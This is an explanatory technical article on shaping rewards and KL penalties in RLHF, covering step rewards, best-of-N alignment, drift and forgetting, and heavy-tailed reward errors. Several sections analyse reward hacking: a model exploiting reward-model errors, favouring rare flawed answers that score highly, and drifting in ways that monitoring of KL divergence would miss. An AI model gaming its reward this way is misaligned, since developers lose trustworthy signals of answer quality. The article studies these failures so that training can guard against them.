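Deliberately wrong answers worked best. Yang and colleagues prompted the model itself to write two incorrect solutions for each group of eight, so that training had mistakes to compare with the correct answers.

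Adding a reward model's score also helped both models, by separating answers that the checker had marked as equally correct. In ordinary RLHF, that score is already the main reward, and two different answers rarely get exactly the same score. GRPO would therefore keep training on groups of equally good answers, using whatever small differences there were in their scores.

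## When does a steeper reward work better?

A steeper reward can work better when the reference model rarely gives the answer people want and the KL penalty is too strong for the raw reward to change that. It can also help when the developer plans to sample several answers and keep the best one. In both cases, the reward model has to be accurate where the curve is steep.

### A biased reference model

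In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that proposed LSC, argue against training on the reward unchanged. In their example, a reference model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β at 1, training on these values multiplies the odds of the neutral answer by about 2.7, which raises its probability only to 23%. Training on rewards of 0 and 3 instead multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability to 69%. The average value to the user is then 1.69 rather than 1.23.

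With only two answers, exaggerating the reward has the same effect as lowering β to 1/3. Both increase the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model from 0.07 to 1.00. More generally, if β is set correctly and the scores are accurate, no other reward can produce a policy with a higher average score than the raw reward does at the same KL divergence. Such a policy would also do better on the training objective, but the raw reward's optimal policy already maximises it.

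The argument for exaggerating rewards assumes that the developer can't lower the penalty weight β, or that some scores are wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that weak penalties lead to degenerate text in practice. They also treat the penalty as a feature of training that the user doesn't care about. The raw reward would be best for a user who valued closeness to the reference model at the rate set by β.

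### The best reward within fixed limits

An unlimited reward for the neutral answer would make the model give that answer every time, but unlimited rewards would be dangerous with an imperfect reward model. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the reward to between 0 and B and ask which reward within those limits is best for the user. They describe this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The developer moves first by choosing a reward, and training then produces the policy given by the tilting formula.

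They prove that the best reward is a step, which gives B to every answer whose utility is above a threshold and 0 to every answer below it. The threshold differs from prompt to prompt and equals the average utility of the policy trained on the step.

The proof asks what happens when the developer slightly raises the reward of one answer, y. If u(y) is its utility and U is the policy's average utility, the rate of change of U is

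π(y) · (u(y) − U) / β

Raising an answer's reward makes it more likely and takes probability from the other answers in proportion to their current shares. This helps the user if the answer is better than average and hurts them if it is worse. At the optimum, no such change can help, so all above-average answers must already have the maximum reward, B, and all below-average answers the minimum, 0. In the political example with B at 3, the threshold between the two groups is 1.69, and this step function gives the rewards of 0 and 3 used above.

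A step reward usually covers several answers, since the best answer may be too rare for a bounded reward to make it common. In an example with five answers and B = 2, Wang and colleagues find that rewarding only the best answer gives an average utility of 1.06. A smoothed step that also rewards two other good answers, which the reference model writes more often than the best one, gives 1.39.

### Finding the threshold and softening the step

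Before training, the developer can use the reference model's answers to work out what policy a given threshold would produce. By the tilting formula, training with a step reward multiplies the weight of every answer above the threshold by k = exp(B/β) and leaves the other weights unchanged. The developer can therefore choose a threshold even though the choice depends on the policy that results from it.

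Wang and colleagues sample answers from the reference model, score them, and look for the threshold m where

k · (total excess of the scores above m) = total shortfall of the scores below m

As m rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so there is only one solution, and repeatedly halving the search interval finds it. Suppose four samples score 0, 1, 2 and 5, with a mean of 2. The threshold is 2.6 when k is 2 and 4.5 when k is 20, which corresponds to B/β of about 3. A larger range of rewards therefore raises the threshold.

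A hard step has obvious drawbacks. A tiny difference in score can change the reward from 0 to B, and all answers on the same side of the threshold get the same reward. Wang and colleagues mostly use a soft version,

B · σ(α · (score − m))

where α sets how sharp the step is. At α = 0, every answer gets B/2 and the policy stays at the reference model. As α grows, the curve approaches the hard step.

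With this formula, a reward can be both steep and saturated. When B is 10 and α is 2, values from their experiments, the slope at the threshold is 5, compared with 1 for the raw reward. The curve is steeper than the raw reward within about 1.4 points of the threshold and flatter beyond that, with a slope of only 0.05 three points above the threshold. Because the total range is fixed, making the curve steeper near the threshold makes it flatter farther away.

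PAR is the same curve with B = 1, α = 1 and the reference answer's score as the threshold. With Fu and colleagues' KL coefficient of 0.005, it has the same optimum as a soft step with B = 200 and β = 1. The two approaches differ mainly in where the curve is steepest and how steep it is there.

### Tests during generation

Wang and colleagues tested the soft step at inference time, by changing how a fixed model picks its tokens, without any RLHF training. They used two existing methods, ARGS and Controlled Decoding (CD). ARGS takes the ten most likely next tokens, scores the text so far with each one added, and picks the token with the best combination of reward and original probability. CD does the same with a small network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. They trained this network on ten sampled answers to each of 10,000 prompts.

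The baselines were the unsteered model, each method with the raw reward, and two of the linear rescalings that Fu and colleagues tested. The prompts came from HH-RLHF and from SHP, a collection of Reddit posts with ranked replies. The table gives the average reward-model score on 1,000 test prompts.

| Model, prompts and method | No steering | Raw | Min-max | Meanstd | Soft step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
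| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.02 | 3.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF, CD | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.00 | 3.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP, CD | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 2.65 | 3.37 |
| Llama3-8B, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.37 | 2.04 |
| Llama3-8B, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 2.83 | 3.29 |

The soft step had the highest score every time, though often by a small margin. The comparison excludes CD on Llama3-8B because CD didn't improve on the unsteered model even with the raw reward.

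These scores come from the same reward model that steered the text, so they can't reveal reward hacking. As a check, GPT-4 rated pairs of answers to 300 prompts from 1 to 10. The soft step's answer did at least as well as the raw reward's in 67% of comparisons on average, and the figures for the two rescalings were 70% and 67%. This is weak evidence of better answers because ties count in the soft step's favour. If a third of the comparisons were ties, two equally good methods would each get 67%.

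The experiments also don't use the theorem's threshold. Wang and colleagues capped k at 2 for numerical stability. They also limited the reward's range on each prompt according to the spread of the sampled scores. Under ARGS, the theorem would give a k of about 12 for a prompt whose scores spanned five points. With k at 2, the threshold is only a little above the average score.

They also compared this threshold with the plain mean, which makes the reward close to PAR. On SHP with Qwen3-8B, their threshold scored 3.40 under ARGS and 3.37 under CD, the mean scored 3.30 and 3.18, and capping the raw score gave 3.29 and 2.96. Moving the threshold slightly above the mean seems to have helped, but nobody has shown that the much stricter threshold in the theorem would work with a real language model.

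### Errors near and above the threshold

The theorem treats the reward model's scores as the user's true utilities, but some scores may be wrong. With a hard threshold, an overestimate directly changes an answer's reward only if it moves the score across the threshold. A mediocre answer then receives the maximum reward instead of 0.

Errors far above the threshold can also do harm because they raise the average that sets the threshold. The table shows how by applying the step, with β = 1, to the earlier example with four answers, where 1% of the reference model's answers are flawed but score 8.

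| Reward | Threshold | Poor (−2) | Ordinary (0) | Good (2) | Flawed (8) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard step, B = 3 | 1.71 | 10% | 6% | 79% | 4% | 0.93 |
| Hard step, B = 4 | 2.44 | 33% | 20% | 12% | 36% | 0.99 |
| Soft step, B = 4, α = 1 | 2.44 | 22% | 17% | 38% | 23% | 0.69 |

With B at 3, the step does better than the cap at 2 or PAR did at about the same drift, because the only difference in reward is between the good answer and the worse ones. With B at 4, the false score of 8 raises the threshold above 2, so the good answer gets no reward and the flawed one gets the full reward. The KL divergence hardly changes, so a developer who monitored only drift would miss the problem. The soft step only partly fixes it.

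Estimating the threshold from a few samples could accidentally help. Ten samples would miss the flawed answer about 90% of the time. In that case, if the other three answers appeared in their usual proportions, the estimated threshold with B at 4 would be about 1.8, and the good answer would still get the full reward.

Wang and colleagues found a related problem. When B was small, a sharper step steadily raised the average score. When B was large, the score rose at first as the step got sharper (higher α), but then fell. The sharp step gave large bonuses to some tokens and none to the rest, which pulled the text too far from what the model would normally write.

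To test the effect of errors, they also added random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to the scores that steered ARGS, then measured the results using scores without the noise. On HH-RLHF, the soft step's average fell from 3.33 to 3.31 and the raw reward's from 3.23 to 3.14. On SHP, the soft step stayed at 3.40, while the raw reward rose from 3.26 to 3.31. Noise shouldn't improve a method, so differences of 0.05 in these tables may mean little. Independent noise is also easier to handle than the errors that reward hacking exploits, which consistently favour certain kinds of answer.

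In a harder test, one reward model steered the text and another scored it. The soft step did best in all three pairings, but in one its lead over the raw reward was only 0.06. The two reward models in that pairing disagreed on 40% of comparisons and picked the same best answer out of ten for only 20% of prompts. When reward models disagree this much about the best answer, a steep reward can amplify one model's mistakes.

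### Training for best-of-N sampling

The best shape depends on what the developer does after training, as well as on the reference model and the reward model. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) consider a developer who will use best-of-N sampling on the trained model and wants the chosen answer to beat the best of N answers from the reference model.

They first replace each score with its percentile among the reference model's answers to the same prompt, a number u from 0 to 1. They estimate it from 100 sampled answers per prompt. If the developer plans to use a single answer, this percentile is itself the best reward for maximising the win rate under a KL penalty. If the developer plans to use best-of-N, the best reward has slope

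N² · F(u)^(N−1) · u^(N−1)

where F(u) is the share of the trained model's answers that fall below u. Moving an answer slightly up the scale matters only if it is the best of its own group and the reference model's best answer lies just above it. The terms in F(u) and u reflect these two conditions, and both are rare at low percentiles. With N at 4, the slope at the start of training, when F(u) = u, is 0.25 for a median answer and 16 at the very top.

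Because F depends on the trained model, the curve and the policy must be solved for together. Balashankar and colleagues found that a simple exponential, exp(10u), does almost as well for best-of-4. Under this curve, moving from the 90th percentile to the top raises the reward about 55 times as much as moving from the 50th to the 60th.

The opposite problem arises when an attacker asks for harmful content N times and uses the worst reply. The developer then wants the worst of N replies to be as good as possible, so the best reward curve is steep at the bottom and flat at the top, such as −exp(−10u). Saturation can therefore help even when the reward model has no errors.

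Balashankar and colleagues tested both curves in RLHF training, using PPO on a small PaLM 2 model with a range of KL coefficients. They compared win rates at similar drift against PPO on the raw reward and three other training methods. The rising exponential improved best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarising Reddit posts. On harmlessness, the curve for the worst case improved worst-of-4 win rates by up to 5%. The judge was a larger PaLM 2 reward model trained on the same datasets, so it may share some of the smaller reward model's errors.

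Those errors matter more when the reward curve is steep at the top. In the four-answer example, the percentiles are 0.65 for the ordinary answer, 0.895 for the good one and 0.995 for the flawed one, counting ties as half. With percentiles as rewards, the reward rises 0.4 times as much from good to flawed as from ordinary to good. The ratio is 1.9 with exp(10u) and 3 with the raw score. Using percentiles removes most of the advantage of an extreme score, and the exponential restores much of it.

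### Graded thresholds for computer programs

A developer who doesn't know where to put a threshold might use several and give partial credit for passing each one. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues tried this in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) with models that write programs for coding contests. Their basic reward is 1 if a program passes every test whose input is shorter than some limit, and 0 otherwise. A low limit also rewards slow programs that would run out of time on large inputs.

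They trained a separate model with each of six limits, the strictest of which included every test. On hard problems, models trained with stricter rewards wrote fewer programs that ran out of time or memory but more that gave wrong answers, so the share of problems solved hardly changed. On one problem about falling bars, the model trained with the loosest limit gave up on a clever method that didn't work and wrote a slow simulation, which passed in all five attempts. The model trained on every test kept revising the clever method and failed all five times.

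The graded reward gave one-sixth of a point for each limit a program passed. Zheng and colleagues also tried a continuous version based on the size of the smallest input that made the program fail. Both rewards produced models on the same trade-off curve as the single limits, and the continuous version did slightly worse.

To explain this, they consider ideal training with a KL penalty. The graded reward is the average of the six single-limit rewards. Since the tilting formula puts the reward in an exponent, averaging rewards means multiplying probabilities:

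π_graded(y) ∝ [π₁(y) · π₂(y) · … · π₆(y)]^(1/6)

The graded policy is therefore the geometric mean of the six single-limit policies, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a reference model writes fast correct programs 10% of the time, slow correct ones 30% and wrong ones 60%, and a full reward multiplies a program's weight by 10. A loose limit that both fast and slow correct programs pass raises the share of fast ones to 22%. A strict limit that only the fast ones pass raises it to 53%, and the average of the two rewards raises it to 39%.

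This shows that partial credit only blends policies that the single limits could already produce. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the blend must lie on the measured curve. They also trained without a KL penalty. And the formula can't explain the trade-off. If only programs that pass every test are useful, the strictest limit is the best step according to Wang and colleagues' theorem, and models trained with looser limits should solve fewer problems. In practice they solved about as many, so the difference must come from how training proceeds on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

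Zheng and colleagues suggest that partial credit fails because it gives the model no information about why a program failed. They tried giving the model its failed programs, with a summary of the test results, as extra training prompts. The 32-billion-parameter model then solved 62.6% of all problems, compared with 61.2% for a control run with the same number of extra attempts but without this information. The gains were smaller and less consistent in other settings.

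## How does the KL penalty trade instruction following against drift?

If the KL coefficient, β, is too large, the trained model keeps the reference model's faults. If it is too small, the model may exploit the reward model's errors or lose abilities it had before training. Tuning β may not fix another weakness of the penalty, which is that it barely increases when an extremely rare answer becomes slightly less rare, however high that answer's score. Capping the reward removes most of the gain from making such answers more likely.

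### How developers apply and tune the penalty

The exact KL divergence is an average over every answer the model could write, so developers estimate it from the answers it writes during training. Lambert shows the usual calculation in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course. The trained model and the reference model each assign a probability to every token of an answer, and the estimate is the sum of the differences between their log-probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.6 under the trained model and 0.3 under the reference model contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A token that training has made less likely contributes a negative amount, so the estimate for a single answer can be negative even though the exact divergence can't.

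Ouyang and colleagues subtracted the penalty from each token's reward. With this method, the penalty is the only feedback until the last token, and the critic has to predict future penalties as well as the reward model's score. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term. Each update reduces the loss, so the penalty pulls the model directly towards the reference model.

Ziegler and colleagues did not fix β. As Lambert describes, they chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β:

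e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

Suppose the target KL divergence is 10 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural) and the measured value is 15. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the KL divergence stays too high, β doubles after 35 such steps. Because β adjusts in this way, runs with different random seeds end at about the same drift, which makes them easier to compare.

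A controller also cancels any linear rescaling of the reward, because it has to change β in the same proportion to reach its target. Only the curvature of the reward then affects the result, so Fu and colleagues could have used a controller to separate the effects of scale and curvature in their comparison.

According to Lambert, developers have since gone back to a small fixed β or no penalty. The open-source training library TRL has deleted its controller, and another library, open-instruct, applies a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss.

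### The alignment tax

When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 with RLHF, it got better at following instructions but worse at several standard tests, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), and French-to-English translation. They called this loss an "alignment tax" because training on human preferences had lowered performance on other tasks that people may care about.

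Their remedy was to mix the PPO updates with updates that make ordinary pretraining text more likely. In effect, this adds a term to the objective:

γ · E[log π(x)]

where x is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets the term's weight. The mixture, which they named PPO-ptx, greatly reduced the losses without lowering the scores that labellers gave the model.

The KL penalty can allow such losses because it measures drift only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Closed questions, the category most similar to SQuAD, made up only 2.6% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by type. A model's behavior on reading comprehension can therefore change a lot while its measured KL divergence barely changes. The pretraining term applies to a much wider range of text.

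### Drift and forgetting

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) later measured how closely forgetting follows drift. It trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. The training settings varied, and some models were trained by reinforcement learning and others by supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

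The KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task's prompts, predicted forgetting best. The size of the weight changes and the sparsity of the updates did not predict it consistently. A quadratic function of this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

In the image experiment, a network that had learned to recognise digits and clothes then learned to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so the task had many solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfect solution closest to the original network. Supervised training on that solution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that drift matters more than the training method.

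Their measure, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the original model's answers, so it becomes large when the trained model has stopped giving answers that the original model often gave. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), averages over the trained model's answers instead, so it becomes large when the trained model often gives answers that the original model rarely gave.

The reinforcement learning runs in these experiments had no KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the small drift to the source of the training data. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers, so each update shifts probability among answers it already gives fairly often. Supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would almost never have written.

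In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty directly. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then measured the average drop in accuracy on the other tasks, including mathematics and safety. The table gives results in percentage points for their larger models. A negative drop means accuracy rose.

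| Model and training task | Gain, supervised | Drop elsewhere, supervised | Gain, GRPO | Drop elsewhere, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

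GRPO produced similar gains and drops with β at 0.05 and at 0, except when the Llama models trained on IFEval. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the model generated new answers to train on at each epoch. Chen and colleagues therefore agree that learning from the model's own answers protects its abilities. The link between KL divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold in their experiments, so drift is a useful warning sign of forgetting but not a reliable measure of it.

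Both groups used rewards that mark an answer right or wrong, so the incentive to change disappears once every answer is right. A reward model's score can keep rising, so these experiments don't show that RLHF can do without the penalty. When Fu and colleagues trained on a reward model's raw score with β at only 0.005, the trained model ended up nearly useless.

The KL penalty also helps preserve variety in the model's answers. Suppose the reference model gives one correct answer 30% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for both. With the penalty, the ideally trained model keeps them in a 3 to 1 ratio, because the tilting formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. Without the penalty, always giving the first answer earns the same reward as mixing the two. If a reward model scores the answers 2.0 and 2.1, the optimum without a penalty never gives the lower-scoring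 one, even though a difference of 0.1 may not reflect a real difference in quality.

### A bounded reward limits drift

If every reward lies between 0 and B, the KL divergence of the ideally trained model π* can't exceed B/β. The reference model pays no penalty, so its value on the training objective is simply its average reward. The ideally trained model must do at least as well:

E_π*[r] − β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≥ E_ref[r]

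Its average reward is at most B, and the reference model's is at least 0. Rearranging gives

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ (E_π*[r] − E_ref[r]) / β ≤ B/β

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the step reward, state a limit of this order and use it to justify treating B as a control on drift. The argument holds for any model that does at least as well as the reference model on the objective, so training doesn't have to be perfect.

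Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove an exact relation for the ideally trained model:

E_π*[r] − E_ref[r] = β · [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)]

The proof starts from the logarithm of the tilting formula, log(π*/π_ref) = r/β − log Z. Averaging the left side over the trained model's answers gives KL(π* ‖ π_ref), and averaging it over the reference model's answers gives −KL(π_ref ‖ π*). Subtracting the second average from the first cancels log Z and gives the result.

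The gain in average reward can't exceed B, so the two KL divergences add up to at most B/β. A bounded reward therefore also limits the divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues linked to forgetting.

An upper limit on the reward is enough to limit KL(π* ‖ π_ref), the direction of drift that the penalty measures. If no reward exceeds M, the same argument gives KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ (M − E_ref[r])/β. This bound applies to a hard cap and to LSC, which have no lower limit. In the earlier example with four answers, LSC's average under the reference model is −1.30 and its maximum is 0, so with β = 1 the KL divergence can't exceed 1.30, and its actual value is 0.30.

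For PAR, B is 1. With β at 0.2, the limit is 5 nats, while the actual divergence in the four-answer example is 0.89 nats. With β at 0.005, as in Fu and colleagues' experiments, the limit is 200 nats. That allows a model to give the same answer every time, even if the reference model would write it only once in 10^87 attempts. A bounded reward limits drift only if β is large enough relative to the bound. The guarantee also fails under GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation and so changes their range.

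In practice, training may also gain less reward than it could for a given amount of drift. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and a seven-billion-parameter model to answer harmful prompts safely. They compared the rewards with the highest possible at each KL divergence, which they estimated from the reference model's answers alone. Best-of-N sampling came close to this maximum, but PPO and GRPO fell far below it at every KL divergence tested.

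A thousand sampled answers per prompt are enough for a developer to make a useful estimate, before training, of how much reward a given amount of drift could bring. But the rewards in this comparison come from a reward model, so a model that gets close to the maximum reward for its drift may do so partly by exploiting the reward model's errors.

### When a tiny drift is enough

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show how a model could gain an enormous proxy reward while barely drifting. Suppose the reference model gives a nonsensical answer with a probability of 10^−12, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10^6. Ordinary answers score about 0. If training raises the nonsensical answer's probability to 0.001, the KL divergence is

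0.001 · log(0.001 / 10^−12) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats

The average reward rises by about 1,000, although the other 999 answers in every 1,000 are no better than before. For the KL penalty to outweigh this gain, β would have to be above about 50,000, which would stop the model from learning anything useful. If the developer caps the reward at 1, the gain is at most 0.001, and a β above about 0.05 is enough to outweigh it.

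Scores are heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. If the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed and have a finite average, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy has an average reward above the target and a KL divergence below the limit.

To construct such a policy, Kwa and colleagues choose a high score s and raise the total probability of all answers above it to c/s. Each of these answers is worth more than s, so together they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is about

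(c/s) · log(c / (s · P(score > s)))

If the probability of a score above s is e^(−s), the logarithm grows about as fast as s, and the KL divergence stays near c. With a heavier tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than s, so the KL divergence falls towards zero as s rises. The tilting formula fails here because Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, is infinite for every β.

The developer has to cap each answer's reward, as PAR does. Applying a sigmoid to the average reward instead would make the problem worse. A tiny drift could then raise the average so far that the sigmoid is almost 1, and drifting further to write better answers would add almost nothing to the reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a controller with a fixed KL target would also fail if reward errors were heavy-tailed. Once hacking had begun, the model could raise its reward by finding answers with more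 extreme reward errors, with little extra drift.

Capping the reward has a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed. For example, an agent that trades shares should account for rare but huge gains and losses, but a cap would remove its incentive to do so.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the seven-billion-parameter Starling. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores on Llama's texts were roughly normally distributed, which means light tails. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Random tokens also poorly represent what a trained chat model writes.

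Because sampling rarely finds extreme scores, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

That is the opposite of the trade in the constructed example, so heavy tails probably don't explain most of the reward hacking seen so far. But the search covered only a small part of the possible texts, and other reward models may behave differently. Light-tailed scores could also contain heavy-tailed errors, although Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

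Reward hacking can still happen with light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β can raise true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall instead, probably because errors and quality were not independent, so the features that inflated the reward also made answers worse.

### A penalty that charges more for rare answers

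A developer can also change the measure of drift. The chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1,

depends on the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, where KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that ratio. Raising a probability from 10^−12 to 0.001 multiplies it by 10^9. The chi-squared divergence is then about one million, compared with a KL divergence of 0.02. With a coefficient of 1, the best the model could do is raise the nonsensical answer's probability to 5 × 10^−7, which adds 0.5 to the average reward.

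More generally, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] ≤ √χ² · (standard deviation of r under π_ref)

If the standard deviation is finite, a small drift by this measure can bring only a small gain in reward, even when the scores are heavy-tailed.

The penalty also changes the model that ideal training would produce. That model gives an answer probability π_ref(y) · (r(y) − c)/(2β) if its reward is above c, and 0 otherwise, where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Above c, an answer's probability therefore rises linearly with its reward instead of exponentially. The table applies this formula to the four-answer example.

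| Reward | Penalty | Poor (−2) | Ordinary (0) | Good (2) | Flawed (8) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | KL, β = 2.2 | 14.9% | 22.2% | 34.9% | 28.1% | 0.90 |
| Raw | Chi-squared, β = 0.5 | 0% | 32.4% | 58.5% | 9.1% | 0.88 |
| PAR | KL, β = 0.2 | 4.2% | 16.9% | 72.0% | 6.9% | 0.89 |

Switching to a chi-squared penalty gives much of the benefit of PAR at nearly the same KL divergence. For answers with reward above c, the chi-squared optimum is the same as the optimum for the reward log(r − c) with a KL penalty and β = 1, so changing the penalty is another way to flatten the reward.

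The chi-squared divergence also limits how much a reward model's errors can grow as the model drifts. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, assume that the reward model learned from the reference model's answers and has a root-mean-square error of ε on them. Its error in estimating the trained model's average reward is then at most

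ε · √(1 + χ²)

when the prompts come from the same distribution. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.1. With a chi-squared divergence of 2, the error is at most 0.17. With a divergence of one million, as in the nonsensical-answer example, the formula gives 100 and so guarantees nothing, even though the KL divergence is tiny.

The main practical difficulty is estimating the chi-squared divergence. An answer whose log-ratio is 20 adds 20 to the total for KL divergence, but about 485 million to the total for chi-squared divergence. A few sampled answers could therefore dominate the estimate and make training unstable.

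Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose another alternative, which compares the situations two policies reach instead of the actions they take. Kwa and colleagues point out that this doesn't remove the weakness if KL divergence is still used to measure the difference.

### Weakening the penalty with a low β or a clip

A lower β amplifies the reward model's errors. If a proxy reward overrates an answer by N, training on the proxy multiplies that answer's weight by exp(N/β) compared with training on the true reward. When N is 0.5, the factor is 1.6 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this factor to derive how much true reward is lost by training on the proxy, and conclude that the loss grows as β falls.

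That does not always happen. If the proxy and the true reward agree on the best answer, both policies converge on it as β approaches zero, and the loss disappears. Under the formula, a low β is risky when the proxy overrates the answers it scores highest.

Developers sometimes clip the penalty as well. A few answers can have very large log-ratios, which make the KL estimate noisy, so developers limit each log-ratio to between −τ and τ. Tang and colleagues show that a smaller τ reduces the sampling noise but introduces a bias that more data can't remove. The bias is at most β times the average amount that clipping cuts off.

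To balance noise and bias, they recommend a threshold that clips a fraction 2α of the log-ratios, with

α = √(log(4/δ) / 2n) + √(log(4/δ) / 2nK)

where n is the number of prompts, K is the number of answers per prompt, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. With 1,000 prompts, eight answers each and 95% confidence, the rule clips about 13% of the log-ratios. With 10,000 prompts, it clips about 4%. The theory assumes a threshold chosen in advance, so Tang and colleagues call the rule a practical heuristic when the developer sets the threshold from the same data.

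Clipping also weakens the penalty's protection. The penalty on an answer can't exceed βτ, so once the answer's log-ratio reaches τ, making the answer more likely doesn't increase the penalty. With β at 0.1 and τ at 10, the maximum penalty is 1. If a flawed answer scores several points above the others, the model would then earn more by giving it every time, however rare it was under the reference model. The B/β limit on drift can also fail, because its proof depends on the unclipped penalty. A developer who clips the penalty therefore has more reason to cap the reward.

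### Why many reasoning recipes drop the penalty

Many developers who train models on tasks with checkable answers now use no KL penalty. The main reason, according to Lambert, is that such rewards are much less prone to overoptimisation than a reward model's scores. If a program can reliably check a proof or a calculation, the developer may want solutions that the reference model would almost never write, and the penalty would discourage them. Without the penalty, the developer also doesn't need to run the reference model during training.

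Lambert shows a run in which OLMo-2-7B was trained using GRPO with no KL penalty (β = 0). Over about a million answers, the reward rose, while the KL divergence first increased and then fluctuated without rising steadily. He considers this pattern healthy. He also reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and that the recent Kimi models used neither a penalty nor a reference model.

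The penalty can still make training more stable. When Lambert and his colleagues trained TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward. They set β to 0 to keep the higher reward. The instability increased in tasks with more than ten turns and was absent in those with fewer than five.

Lambert attributes much of this instability to differences between the version of the model that writes the answers and the version being updated. The writing version may be slightly out of date, or its software may calculate slightly different probabilities. Newer methods such as DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization) estimate the difference between the two versions and ignore tokens where it is too large. Because the writing version is also updated during training, this limit does not stop drift from accumulating over a long run,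 nor does it protect against a flawed reward.

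## What do penalties for length and other unwanted traits achieve?

A length penalty usually makes answers shorter, but it can also make them worse. Unlike the KL penalty, the penalties in this section each target one trait, most often length. They can give a curt answer a higher reward than a complete one, and they can cause a different fault in the model, such as overconfidence.

### How much of RLHF's improvement was length?

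In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT has general questions with human comparisons, Stack has technical questions with answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated comparisons. Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack, and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

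"A Long Way to Go" separated the effect of length from other improvements by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the reward rose within each bin. Gains within bins made up only 2% of the total increase in reward on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD, and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit before training.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

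1 − |length / L − 1|

This reward rises until the answer reaches a target length L, then falls. The table shows win rates against the starting model, with average length in brackets.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
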